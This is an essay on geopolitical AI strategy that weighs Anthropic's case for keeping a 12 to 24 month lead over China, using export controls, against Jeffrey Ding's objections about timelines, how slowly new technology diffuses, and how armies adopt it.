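Aschenbrenner expected Washington to treat AGI as a national security emergency. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts against events and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Washington loosened export controls and pursued commercial deals, which Aschenbrenner had not predicted.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* calls for the most powerful AI systems in the world and stricter enforcement of export controls, but it also says that the United States must "drive adoption" of American AI, hardware and standards everywhere. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) contrasts this with Biden's last chip export rules, which concentrated on restriction. Trump withdrew those rules and announced large AI deals with the Gulf states.

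David Sacks has defined the administration's goal in two different ways. He said that if American companies have about 80 per cent of the AI market in five years, "it means we won", according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. In MeriTalk's *Sacks lays out how US can win AI race, warns of repercussions*, he applies the same figure to American technology's share of the world's compute. A Chinese model running on Nvidia chips in Brazil would count towards the compute goal but would take customers from American developers.

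| Version | What America should lead in | How it should get there | What China would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence, by about two years | Secure laboratories and data centres built at home | A share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference, in return for accepting safety rules |
| Amodei's entente, 2024 | Powerful AI, even if only for a time | A coalition of democracies that limits rivals' chips | A share of the benefits, if it stops competing |
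| Anthropic, 2026 | The most capable models, by 12 to 24 months, and adoption | Tighter chip controls, action against distillation, exports | Talks on AI safety |
| Trump administration | The most powerful systems and worldwide use of American technology | Exports, faster construction, fewer rules | Some chips, under conditions |

The administration also differs from Amodei over partners. He wanted a coalition of democracies, but the administration is also working with the Gulf monarchies. It does have a coalition with six countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, to protect the supply of chips and critical minerals, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI*. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* gives an economic reason for having partners of some kind, which is that America can't match China's scale alone.

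### Jeffrey Ding's reply

Two weeks after Anthropic's paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding answered it in his newsletter, ChinAI. He compared the company's certainty to religious dogma and challenged seven of its assumptions. His most important objections concern timing, the spread of new technology, China's record in using it, and the paper's use of only two scenarios.

Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and that Anthropic has now moved the date to 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

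This is a fair reason to doubt the date, but not a strong one to expect a long wait. The forecast moved by a year or two, and models improved enormously in the meantime. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

Ding is more persuasive about how a false deadline affects policy. Chip controls may encourage China to build its own advanced chip industry, and may lead suppliers to reorganise so that future controls no longer affect them. These drawbacks would come too late to matter much if AI changes the balance of power in two years, but they could outweigh the benefits if it takes ten years or more. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls. That shows it already wanted an independent industry,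 though the controls may have strengthened that desire.

His main evidence is the history in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which found that more than ten general-purpose technologies took a long time to spread. Electricity, which he and Allan Dafoe had examined in *Engines of Power* (2021), changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Ding therefore doubts that an army could get much out of a new model in weeks. He adds that Anthropic's source for the claim is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated how far AI has improved drones.

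The value of a lead depends largely on how fast each side adopts the technology. Suppose America gets a new military capability 18 months before China, and each army needs ten years to spread it through its forces at a steady rate. Five years after the Americans start, they are halfway there and the Chinese are 35 per cent of the way. If each army needs only three months, the Americans have it everywhere for 15 months before the Chinese can begin. But if the Chinese need seven years while the Americans need ten, the Chinese draw level five years after the Americans start.

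Anthropic's bad scenario resembles this last case, because in it China has slightly weaker models but uses them better. Ding thinks China's record suggests otherwise. China has strong cloud computing companies such as Alibaba, yet its businesses use the cloud at about half the American rate. He also finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff between its army and its industry. China may do better with AI than with the cloud, and its government is pushing hard for that. But Anthropic assumes the push will succeed, and the cloud figures are a reason to doubt it.

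Ding also rejects the choice between American and Chinese leadership, because the two countries' AI systems are already mixed. The American start-up Perplexity has offered its customers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and a version of DeepSeek's R1 that was further trained to remove its censorship. Similarly, Späth argues that smaller states can't be fully independent but can choose whom they depend on, and for what.

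He quotes the scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that American officials once expected the internet to spread democracy, but it didn't free China, Russia or Iran. Yoo and Mueller also doubt that Chinese internet infrastructure would make other governments more repressive unless they were already inclined that way. AI could be different because it may do the work of censors and informers, while the internet only carried messages. But a democracy that buys a cheap Chinese model won't necessarily use it to spy on its citizens, and an autocracy might use an American model to spy on its own.

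*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay first published in Current Affairs, attacks the fourth premise more directly. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a country governs itself, and that other countries should ask whether that country is aggressive. The distinction is useful, but Anthropic and Aschenbrenner do give reasons to worry about China's conduct abroad, including hacking and threats towards Taiwan.

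### Is AI spreading faster than electricity?

A reader who admired Ding's book objected that his post hardly takes seriously the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself, which could increase its capabilities enormously in less than the decades new technologies usually take to spread. Unlike electric motors, AI might also help people adopt it, for instance by writing the software that connects it to a company's records.

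AI has spread quickly. By February 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT's release, about one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models, according to Pruet and colleagues. AI runs over the internet that people already have, whereas electricity needed new power stations and wires.

But using a technology is easier than reorganising around it. Factory owners at first used electricity just to replace their central source of mechanical power, and Pruet and colleagues think people may be making a similar mistake with AI. By their rough estimate, the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce in a day several times the text of every book ever written. Output on that scale hasn't changed the foundations of national power, either because nobody has found a way to use it for that or because the models aren't good enough.

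Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone served a feast with his jaw wired shut. His view supports Ding's, and it appears in a paper written at OpenAI, which has no obvious reason to play down what AI can do.

The evidence from AI research supports Anthropic's case better. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, but Ding cites an OpenAI experiment to show how much people still had to adapt. Three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work, and their main job became designing conditions in which AI agents could work well. Ding asks how long such changes would take across a whole economy or army.

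Hospitals and armies may be slow to adopt AI, but AI developers don't have to wait for them. A few laboratories could reorganise quickly and build much better models, widening the gap between what the technology can do and what everyone else does with it. In that case, transformative AI would arrive as soon as Anthropic expects but spread as slowly as Ding expects.

The Pentagon's Maven programme suggests how both could be right about armies too. It was under way by 2018 but wasn't helping planners choose more than 1,000 targets in a day until 2026. That is faster than electrification but much slower than Anthropic's "weeks". Once an army has such a system, though, it may be able to upgrade the model fairly quickly. Ding's history describes the slow first installation, and Anthropic's timescale is more plausible for later upgrades. A lead in models could therefore become more valuable as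 more of each army comes to rely on AI.

A short lead probably matters most in cybersecurity. The makers of Firefox got results from Mythos within weeks, because they could test and repair their software without building anything physical. If American companies get such a model a year before Chinese hackers do, they have a year to fix what it finds. Ding isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, but even if it doesn't, defenders benefit from having it first.

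There is still little evidence that AI will speed up scientific research. Pruet and colleagues think the case is getting stronger, but they found very few measurements of AI's effect, and their account of a century of progress in a decade remains a thought experiment. AI has shown promise in the search for better superconductors, which could help navies detect submarines, but they report no breakthrough.

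### Which premises do the critics have to defeat?

Critics can accept that a Chinese lead would be bad, that AI will make repression easier, and that the leading country will influence the rules. None of this shows that a lead of 12 to 24 months is worth much, or that chip controls would produce one.

A critic can reject Anthropic's policy by refuting just one of the more technical claims behind it. If transformative AI is decades away, the controls have time to backfire. If armies absorb it slowly, a lead of a year or two makes little difference to the balance of power. And if Chinese developers can keep up with far less compute, the controls won't produce the lead. Ding focuses on the first two objections, and the evidence so far supports him better on the second. The third objection also has some support, since America's huge advantage in chips and money has given it a lead of only a few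 months.

A critic can also accept all five premises and still oppose hurrying. The physicist Max Tegmark argued against the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*, writing that if the two countries fight an AGI race, "the only winners will be machines". Anthropic's argument works only if whoever builds transformative AI can also control it, so a critic who doubts this can reject the argument without disputing its claims about China.

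The case for staying ahead of China doesn't by itself justify deregulation. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) notes that advocates of deregulation tend to justify it by the need to keep pace with China. But their argument also assumes that safety rules would reduce America's lead by more than the rules' benefits justify. Anthropic evidently doesn't accept that assumption. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company published its own proposals for regulating AI alongside Amodei's June essay and asked for binding audits of the most capable models.

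If compute decides who leads, rules should matter to the race mainly when they affect compute. A two-year wait for a permit delays the compute a large data centre would provide, so someone who accepts Anthropic's argument has a reason to want faster permits. An audit that takes a few weeks may delay a product, but it doesn't change how many chips America or China has.
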